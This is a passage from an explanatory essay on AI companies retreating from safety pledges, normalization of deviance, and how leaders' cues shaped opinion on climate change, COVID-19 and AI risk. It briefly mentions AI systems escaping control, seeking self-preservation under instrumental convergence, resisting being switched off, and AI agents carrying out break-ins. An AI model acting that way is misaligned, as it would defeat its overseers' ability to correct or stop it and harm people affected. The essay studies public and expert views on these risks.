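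Several conditional pledges together may require nothing, even if each one sounds like a reasonable compromise. Suppose four companies each promise to pause if the other three do. They all keep their word whether everybody pauses or nobody does. If nobody has paused, one company has to go first or a government has to make them all pause at once.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the institute on 37 indicators, mainly from public documents, and five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, so others might dispute their judgement that the changes have undermined safety frameworks across the industry. It is much easier to check whether a company has deleted a sentence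 from its policy.

Anthropic still ranked first in the index, with a C+, a little over four months after dropping its pledge. Because a ranking compares companies with one another, a company has little reason to fear falling in it when its rivals are weakening their pledges too.

### Normalization of deviance

Companies can also become less cautious without announcing a change. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are prone to a process that sociologist Diane Vaughan identified in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. An organisation departs from a safety standard, nothing goes wrong, and after enough repetitions its staff treat the departure as normal.

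For years before the Challenger disaster, engineers knew that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was dangerous. The night before the disaster, engineers warned that the seals could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues stress that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe.

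They identify four causes of such drift, and find them in *Challenger*, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft:

- Commercial or political pressure makes safety checks look like obstacles.
- Managers treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Warnings get lost between departments.
- Regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee. Boeing's own employees, for instance, did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX as safe.

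Barkett and colleagues argue that all four are now at work in AI companies, which compete intensely and largely define and enforce their own safety tests.

The second cause rests on the error of treating a run of releases without a disaster as proof of safety. If each release of a new model carried a 10% risk of disaster, a company would still have about a 12% chance of making 20 releases without one. Its managers might reasonably feel reassured by that record, but they could not rule out a serious risk. AI companies have even less reason for confidence, because each new model can do things its predecessors could not.

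The argument is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues do not test it. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they say the cases show how drift works rather than how often it leads to disaster. To estimate that, researchers would need to include organisations that drifted without a disaster, and others under similar pressure that did not drift. They would also have to measure drift inside AI companies, for instance by tracking whether staff approve releases after test results that would once have led them to block a release.

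Anthropic's decision in February does not fit Vaughan's theory especially well. The company changed its policy openly and blamed competition, whereas people in Vaughan's account hardly notice that their standards are slipping. Repeated small revisions could be a better place to look for drift. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July, though these changes could equally have corrected mistakes or tightened rules.

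### Erosion in the industry and among the public

Four companies have weakened similar pledges, which looks like erosion within the industry, where each unpunished retreat makes the next one easier. The companies may instead have responded separately to the same pressures, since all faced strong competition and little regulation. Researchers could test these explanations by dating each change and asking managers what penalty they expected before and after a rival's retreat. If managers expected a smaller penalty after each unpunished retreat, erosion would be the better explanation.

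Broken pledges can weaken norms among the public only if people know that a company made a pledge and dropped it. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported the July finding to radio listeners, but a broadcast is not evidence that many people noticed or remembered it. The large majority who told Quinnipiac in September that they wanted independent safety standards may have heard about the weakened pledges and become angry, or may never have heard of the pledges.

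Companies also influence what the public would count as a breach. *What is Safety* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 public documents about safety from three chatbot makers. The companies described risks as urgent and spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments, but left it unclear who would answer for a failure. The study did not examine the documents' readers, but someone who learns what safety means mainly from such documents may find it hard to say when a company has fallen short.

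A frank explanation might also reduce disapproval. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* reports experiments in which people's tolerance of politicians who broke democratic norms depended on how researchers had encouraged them to think about honesty. People encouraged to value factual accuracy became less tolerant. If the same applies to companies, a chief executive who sounds sincere about having to abandon a pledge might escape criticism that a secretive one would face for doing the same thing.

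### How to test for erosion among the public

Researchers could adapt Clayton and colleagues' design to test how broken pledges affect norms on AI risk. They would invent several AI developers, to avoid existing opinions about real ones, and tell every participant that each company had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Participants would be randomly assigned to five groups. The first would read that the companies kept the promise despite some harm to their business. The second would read that they dropped it and faced no consequences, and the third that they dropped it and lost customers and government contracts. The fourth would read the second version plus a statement from each chief executive blaming competition. The fifth, a control group, would read unrelated news about the same companies. Participants would read about a new company in each of three sessions, and the researchers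 would question them again after three months.

Comparing the second and third groups would isolate the effect of punishment, which neither experiment with Trump's posts did. Participants would rate how wrong it is to drop such a pledge and guess how others would rate it, with a payment for accuracy. They would also estimate how likely the next company is to suffer for doing the same, and say whether the law should require a pause. The answers could separate three reactions that opinion polls tend to mix together:

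| Reaction to unpunished breaches | Own disapproval | Disapproval expected from others | Support for a legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stop minding | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| People think that others have stopped minding | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| People turn against the companies | Rises | Unchanged or rises | Rises |

The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups. They would need about four times as many to detect a difference of that size between Democrats' and Republicans' reactions. Engineers and managers at AI companies would be harder to recruit, even for a smaller version of the study, but their expectations most directly affect whether the next company keeps its pledge.

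## Climate, the pandemic and AI compared: audiences and sources of authority

Most experiments on leaders' statements concern subjects such as immigration, elections and taxes, which have little in common with AI. Climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic are closer comparisons, because in both, scientists warned of a danger and politicians told the public how seriously to take it. But a finding from either field may not hold for AI if the conditions that produced it are absent. For example, some researchers think Republicans came to doubt climate science partly because prominent Democrats championed it, whereas the best-known warnings about AI have come from company founders and scientists.

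Four features of a subject probably affect how much a leader's statements influence people. If one group has clear authority, people know whom to ask, and if its members agree, it hardly matters which member they ask. Once the political parties have taken opposite sides, people can choose speakers for their party instead of their knowledge. People who can check a claim against their own lives depend less on any speaker.

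| | Climate change | COVID-19 in 2020 | AI danger in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an authority | Climate scientists, though politicians are often the best-known messengers | Doctors and health officials, alongside presidents and governors | Company founders, university scientists, politicians and religious leaders |
| Whether authorities agree | Scientists agree that humans are warming the planet | Health bodies recommended distancing, but some heads of government contradicted them | Experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe |
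| Whether parties have taken sides | Hardly before 1997, strongly by 2017 | Within months in the United States | Partly: the president calls the danger a hoax, but some Republican lawmakers disagree |
| Whether people can check claims from experience | Only with difficulty, because the change is slow | Partly, as people around them fell ill | Partly for jobs and chatbots, not for extinction |

AI differs most from climate change in how far its experts disagree, so people who want to defer to experts still have to decide which ones. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers it effectively zero.

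Yet disagreement among experts does not seem to divide political parties. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* compares news coverage of several scientific subjects. A dissenting expert appeared in about 17% of climate articles that featured an expert, and in roughly 40% of those on genetically modified food and nuclear power. The parties nevertheless split over climate, while genetically modified food stayed largely out of party politics. Experts who argue about AI in public may confuse people, but they will probably not turn Democrats and Republicans against each other unless politicians join in.

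### How the parties divided over climate

Before the negotiations over the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, Republican and Democratic voters held similar beliefs about climate change. The gap between the parties in the share who worried a great deal about it grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

A common explanation is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks persuaded Republicans to doubt the science. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans were also reacting against Democratic politicians. They combined nearly 200 polls into a yearly measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one from 2001. They used software to track how often politicians from each party appeared in climate news and what position they took. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were more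 closely associated with cues from Democratic politicians than with cues from Republican ones.

Merkley and Stecula report in an essay for the Breakthrough Institute that Democratic politicians appeared increasingly often in climate coverage from 2006, at times in over half of all stories, and that at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or action. Republican politicians appeared less often over time, eventually in under 10% of stories. Fewer than 20% of their messages cast doubt on the science while George W. Bush was president, and the share that rejected climate science or climate policy did not pass 40% until Barack Obama's second term. Republican voters therefore heard a clear message from Democrats, while their own party's messages were infrequent and mixed.

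The timing also fits a rival explanation, that hostile media coverage persuaded viewers rather than cues from Democratic politicians. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, released his film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, when 75% of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him. A year later Fox News stepped up its climate coverage with stories that portrayed the issue as a hoax by self-serving scientists and liberal politicians, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Competing Media Stories and U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change*. More than half of Fox's climate stories in 2007 featured Gore. Software that counts mentions of politicians would record such a story as containing a Democratic cue, even if the presenter's mockery of Gore persuaded the viewer.

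Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment with 3,000 Americans. Reading that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science made Republicans report more sceptical views, even with no presenter mocking the politicians. Some may have been expressing dislike of Democrats rather than a belief about the climate. The experiment also does not show how much of the 49-point gap such endorsements caused.

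Leaders have this influence over only some scientific questions. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives, but did not predict whether they rejected evolution. A plausible reason is that people learn what to think about evolution at home and in church, long before they hear a politician discuss it. Few families have taught their children a view on runaway AI, so in this respect AI resembles climate change in the 1990s.

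The partisan gap on climate grew by about 2 points a year between 2000 and 2017. If the parties moved apart over AI at that pace, ordinary polls would take about four years to detect it, because their margin of error on a change in the partisan gap is roughly 8 points. So the small partisan gaps that pollsters found on some AI questions in the autumn of 2026 don't guarantee that AI will stay out of party politics. A slow divide is also hard to trace to one speech, because voters will have heard many others by the time anyone can measure it.

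AI may be dividing Americans faster than climate did. In YouGov's surveys, liberals' concern that AI could end humanity rose by nearly 7 points a year relative to conservatives' over about three years from 2023. This rate is not strictly comparable with the climate rate, which compares Democrats with Republicans, because liberals and conservatives usually differ more than the parties do.

Merkley and Stecula's account also suggests watching who delivers the warnings. If Democrats campaign on AI safety and Republican senators who share their concern get little coverage, Republican voters will hear about the danger mainly from politicians they dislike. Trump's comparison of AI fears with global warming encourages those voters to associate the warnings with Democrats. A Republican messenger might help. *Correlates of COVID-19 Preventative Behaviors before and after Vaccination Availability*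 describes an experiment in which conservatives trusted a message promoting social distancing more when a Republican delivered it.

Neighbours may influence people's opinions more than anyone in the news does. A study co-written by Wang, which uses American county data from 1990 to 2024, concludes that social pressure shaped opinion on climate change much more than the media did. Leaders can still matter, since neighbours may repeat what they say. But the finding suggests that a warning about AI will have more effect where people feel free to discuss it.

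### What people did after leaders spoke about COVID-19

On 15 March 2020 Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, joined a street demonstration, where he took selfies and bumped fists with supporters despite social distancing advice. On 24 March, in a speech that every television and radio station had to broadcast, he said the country should return to normal and that, because of his athletic past, Covid-19 would be no more than a "little flu" for him.

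In *More than Words*, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2021) used mobile phone data to test whether Bolsonaro's followers changed their behaviour after two events at which he played down the disease or opposed distancing. They identified the events by measuring how much of the front pages of four leading newspapers covered him doing so each day. Google searches and reactions to his family's tweets confirmed that these two events stood out.

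The phone data came from about 60 million devices. For 3,975 of Brazil's 5,571 municipalities, it gave the share of phones that stayed within 450 metres of home each day. The researchers classed a municipality as pro-government according to its vote in the 2018 presidential election. In simplified form, their model is

Y(*m*, *d*) = A(*m*) + B(*d*) + Σ α(*l*)T(*m*, *d* − *l*) + other factors

where Y is the share of phones that stayed near home in municipality *m* on day *d*. A allows for lasting differences between municipalities, such as one being a farming town and another a city. B allows for anything that affected all of Brazil on one day, such as bad news from Italy. T equals 1 for a pro-government municipality on the day of an event and 0 otherwise. The sum runs from ten days before an event to ten days after it, so α(3), for instance, is the extra change in pro-government places three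 days after Bolsonaro acted.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of phones staying near home rises from 40% to 50% in places that voted against Bolsonaro, and from 38% to 46% in places that voted for him. The estimated effect would be a fall of 2 points (8 minus 10), even though distancing rose in both groups. The actual result should be read the same way, because distancing was increasing across Brazil at the time, with the average index rising from 0.25 in February to 0.53 in early April.

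Distancing in pro-government municipalities fell relative to others immediately after the events, and the effect lasted at least a week. Trends in the two groups had not differed significantly before the events, which makes it less likely that they were already diverging. Card records from a large bank showed a matching rise in shopping in person, so the extra movement was not all outdoor exercise. Pharmacy purchases and recorded COVID-19 cases rose about six days later. The abstract of the journal version, *More than Words* (2023), reports the distancing and card spending results but does not mention cases, so the rise in cases may be less certain.

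The effect was concentrated in places with more local media and more active Twitter accounts, as one would expect if people had to hear the president to be influenced by him. It was also stronger in places with more Evangelical Christians, who had voted heavily for him.

This is strong evidence that a leader's words can change what people do, but the method captures only the difference between places. If Bolsonaro's opponents became more careful in reaction to him, part of the estimated fall reflects their added caution. If he made people everywhere less careful, the estimate is too small. The study's own epidemic model suggests that the total number of extra infections was about twice what the comparison between places shows.

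The phone data also cannot show why people went out. In a short account of the study, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata write that leaders may influence behaviour by giving people information or by setting a social norm. Some supporters may have gone out because they had concluded that the virus was mild, and others because they no longer expected disapproval for shaking hands, even though they thought the virus was as dangerous as before. Researchers would need a survey to distinguish these reasons.

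In the United States, Grossman and colleagues (2020) used phone data to study how people responded when governors asked them on Twitter to stay at home. Democratic counties followed these appeals more closely than Republican counties did, according to *How Social Media Comments Inform the Promotion of Mask-Wearing*. Party loyalty is not the only possible reason, since Democratic counties tend to be more urban and more of their residents could probably work from home. Still, the comparison with Brazil suggests that leaders may change behaviour more easily by telling people to do what many already want to do, as Bolsonaro did, than by asking for a sacrifice, as the governors did.

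Studies of AI opinion rarely measure behaviour like this, partly because there is less of it to measure. In a pandemic, everyone decides each day whether to go out, and phones record the choice. People who fear that AI could escape control have few comparable decisions to make. They can write to a senator, give money to a campaign or stop using a chatbot, but most will do none of these. Researchers could still use the Brazilian method by picking the most prominent statements by front-page coverage, then comparing how many people in Republican and Democratic districts contacted Congress about AI in the ten days before and after each one.

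### When people can check the claim

When a leader says a virus is harmless, people may see evidence to the contrary at their local hospital. Barbalat and Franck (2022), in *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility*, found that in the first period of the pandemic, an area's Republican partisanship was associated with more movement when governments tightened their rules and less movement when deaths rose. This suggests that many Republicans objected to being told what to do but responded to the danger once they saw evidence of it. Partisanship was also associated with more movement as the months passed, so the evidence did not permanently remove the political difference.

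In other research, reviewed in *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, party identity often outweighed direct experience. The paper's example is a survey of 6,383 American adults, in which party predicted people's distress, sense of threat and support for restrictions better than job or wage loss did. But people who lose a job learn about the cost of the restrictions rather than the danger of the virus, so this is a weak test of whether experience of the disease can override a leader's influence.

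*Impact of political partisanship on public interest in infection prevention measures* found that Americans in more Democratic states searched online more for information on masks, hand washing, quarantine and distancing. The link with party weakened over three waves of infection, though it remained fairly strong for distancing and quarantine. Over the same months, many leading Republicans at first called the virus a hoax or no worse than flu, then reversed their position as it spread. Republican opinion shifted with them before the parties moved apart again. Voters may therefore have been responding to events directly, to their leaders, or to leaders who were themselves responding to events.

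For AI, this kind of correction should work on claims about jobs but not on claims about extinction, because the first decisive evidence of extinction could come too late to help. Break-ins by AI agents fall in between. They have happened, but people who distrust the companies, investigators and journalists who reported them can dismiss those accounts.

### Founders, scientists and other authorities on AI

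An oil company's chief executive has an obvious interest in climate policy but is not regarded as a leading climate scientist. The heads of frontier AI developers are experts on AI, have billions at stake in it and are also celebrities. Someone who hears one of them warn of catastrophe cannot easily tell whether she is responding to the speaker's expertise, financial interest or fame.

Their position also makes it harder to apply a rule that people could use on climate change, which was to be suspicious of reassurance from the industry. In AI, people with similar interests have said opposite things, as Amodei and Zuckerberg did about a slowdown in September 2026, so a listener who distrusts the industry has grounds to dismiss both.

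University scientists have less money at stake but are less famous, and they disagree with one another. Politicians reach far more people, but party loyalties affect how people respond to them. Religious leaders have moral authority. A pope has no special knowledge of whether an AI system could escape control, but many people accept his judgement on what its builders owe to others. He may therefore affect the injunctive norm more than beliefs about the danger. The quotation from Pope Leo XIV that Toscano and Stone showed to voters was a moral claim of this sort.

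Influential people in AI have somewhat different worries from the public. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared 330 Americans with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. The list included 43 chief executives and founders, as well as researchers, artists and government advisers. The researchers took the influential figures' views from their interviews with *Time*, and asked members of the public to write down their own hopes and fears. The table shows the five most common themes in each group, with the number of mentions.

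| Members of the public | Influential figures |
|---|---|
| Fewer jobs (144) | Fewer jobs (13) |
| Better medicine and other social services (74) | Loss of privacy (12) |
| Irresponsible use of AI (66) | Irresponsible use of AI, and the need for oversight (11) |
| Higher productivity (65) | More innovation (10) |
| Misinformation (55) | More global conflict (8) |

The public and influential figures both mentioned jobs most. Moreira and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that the public fears losing control of AI, while influential figures call for regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. Comparing themes cannot establish that motive. The influential figures were also answering journalists' questions about their work, which may explain why they talked more about oversight and innovation than about deepfakes.

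Participants then voted on which of 40 goals and dangers, taken from the interviews, most deserved money over the next ten years. Each participant chose one item from each of ten random pairs. Preventing AI from destroying humanity came sixth. Avoiding competition between democratic and authoritarian countries came 39th, and preventing strict regulation from slowing AI came last. Each item appeared at most about 165 times, so differences between neighbouring ranks mean little, but the gap between sixth and last is too large to be chance. These Americans evidently did not share the priorities of politicians who argue that regulation would let China take the lead.

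The public's ranking was closer to academics' priorities than to those of billionaires and people who work in Silicon Valley. This may help academics win trust, but it does not show that anyone followed them. Participants read the views of at least five influential figures before they voted, so the ranking could partly reflect those views. A more useful experiment would have shown the views to a random half of participants only after they voted.

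Before showing people anyone else's hopes and fears, the website also asked them how widely they thought others shared their own. Moreira and colleagues have released their anonymised data, so other researchers could check whether those who feared losing control of AI believed they were alone in that fear.

### AI experts and local officials

Specialists might react to a famous speaker less than the public does, because they can judge the argument for themselves. The survey of AI experts that randomly assigned texts by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner found no significant change in their views. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, including one about whether people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but experts who read a news article that never mentioned extinction responded much as the others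 did. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing but still hardly changed their minds.

This is weak evidence that experts can't be persuaded. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and 87 finished, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the survey could easily have missed a difference of half a point on its five-point scale. Many of the experts had probably seen the main arguments before, too.

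These experts did not always know much about AI safety. About 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the safety literature better were more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) thought that people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Reading about safety may have made them more worried, or they may have read more about it because they were already worried. Either way, a listener who defers to "AI experts" may be relying on people who know how to build AI systems but have read little about how they might go wrong.

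In the same survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A journalist could use these answers to write opposite headlines, and a headline based on either figure alone would mislead the public about what experts think.

Local officials are a different kind of specialist audience, since they may have to write rules about AI without knowing much about it. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 52% of elected county, city and township officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Officials who feel this way have good reason to look to others for guidance.

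These officials changed their views substantially between spring 2022, when 524 answered, and May and June 2023, when 504 did.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effects by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

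The gap between the parties on regulation halved, from 32 points to 16. Neither national party had yet made AI a major issue, so Republican officials could come to favour regulation without defying their leaders. The survey cannot show what persuaded them. ChatGPT was released between the two rounds, and leading executives and scientists signed the statement on extinction during the second round. Repeating the questions would show whether Republican officials still favour regulation now that the president opposes it.

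### Evidence from other countries

The best evidence from outside the United States that a leader's words change behaviour comes from Brazil during the pandemic. It may not apply to a president who posts on social media, because Brazilian stations had to broadcast Bolsonaro's speech, whereas Americans can easily avoid Trump's posts. Brazil's state governors were also imposing distancing rules while the president attacked them, so people could choose which authority to follow.

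In experiments on AI, Battiston and colleagues surveyed Germans and Italians, and Hoes and Gilardi surveyed Britons. Neither study tested a real leader. A German voter may also interpret the same warning differently from an American one. To her, Amodei and Altman are foreign businessmen, and she can infer little about her own party's position from whether Trump likes them.

Tesler compared opinion on global warming across countries and over time, and also ran an experiment. In each case, opinion depended strongly on how common ideological cues were. This gives some reason to expect that a country whose parties all say much the same about AI will stay less divided over it, even if its people read the same warnings from California.

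The public's initial attitudes to AI also differ between countries. Moreira and colleagues cite research by Kapania and others in which Indians were much more optimistic about AI than people in Western countries tend to be. A founder who warns an Indian audience of an AI catastrophe may therefore be contradicting what most listeners believe and what they think their neighbours believe. In the United States in 2026, the same warning would mostly confirm listeners' own beliefs and their impression of what their neighbours believe.
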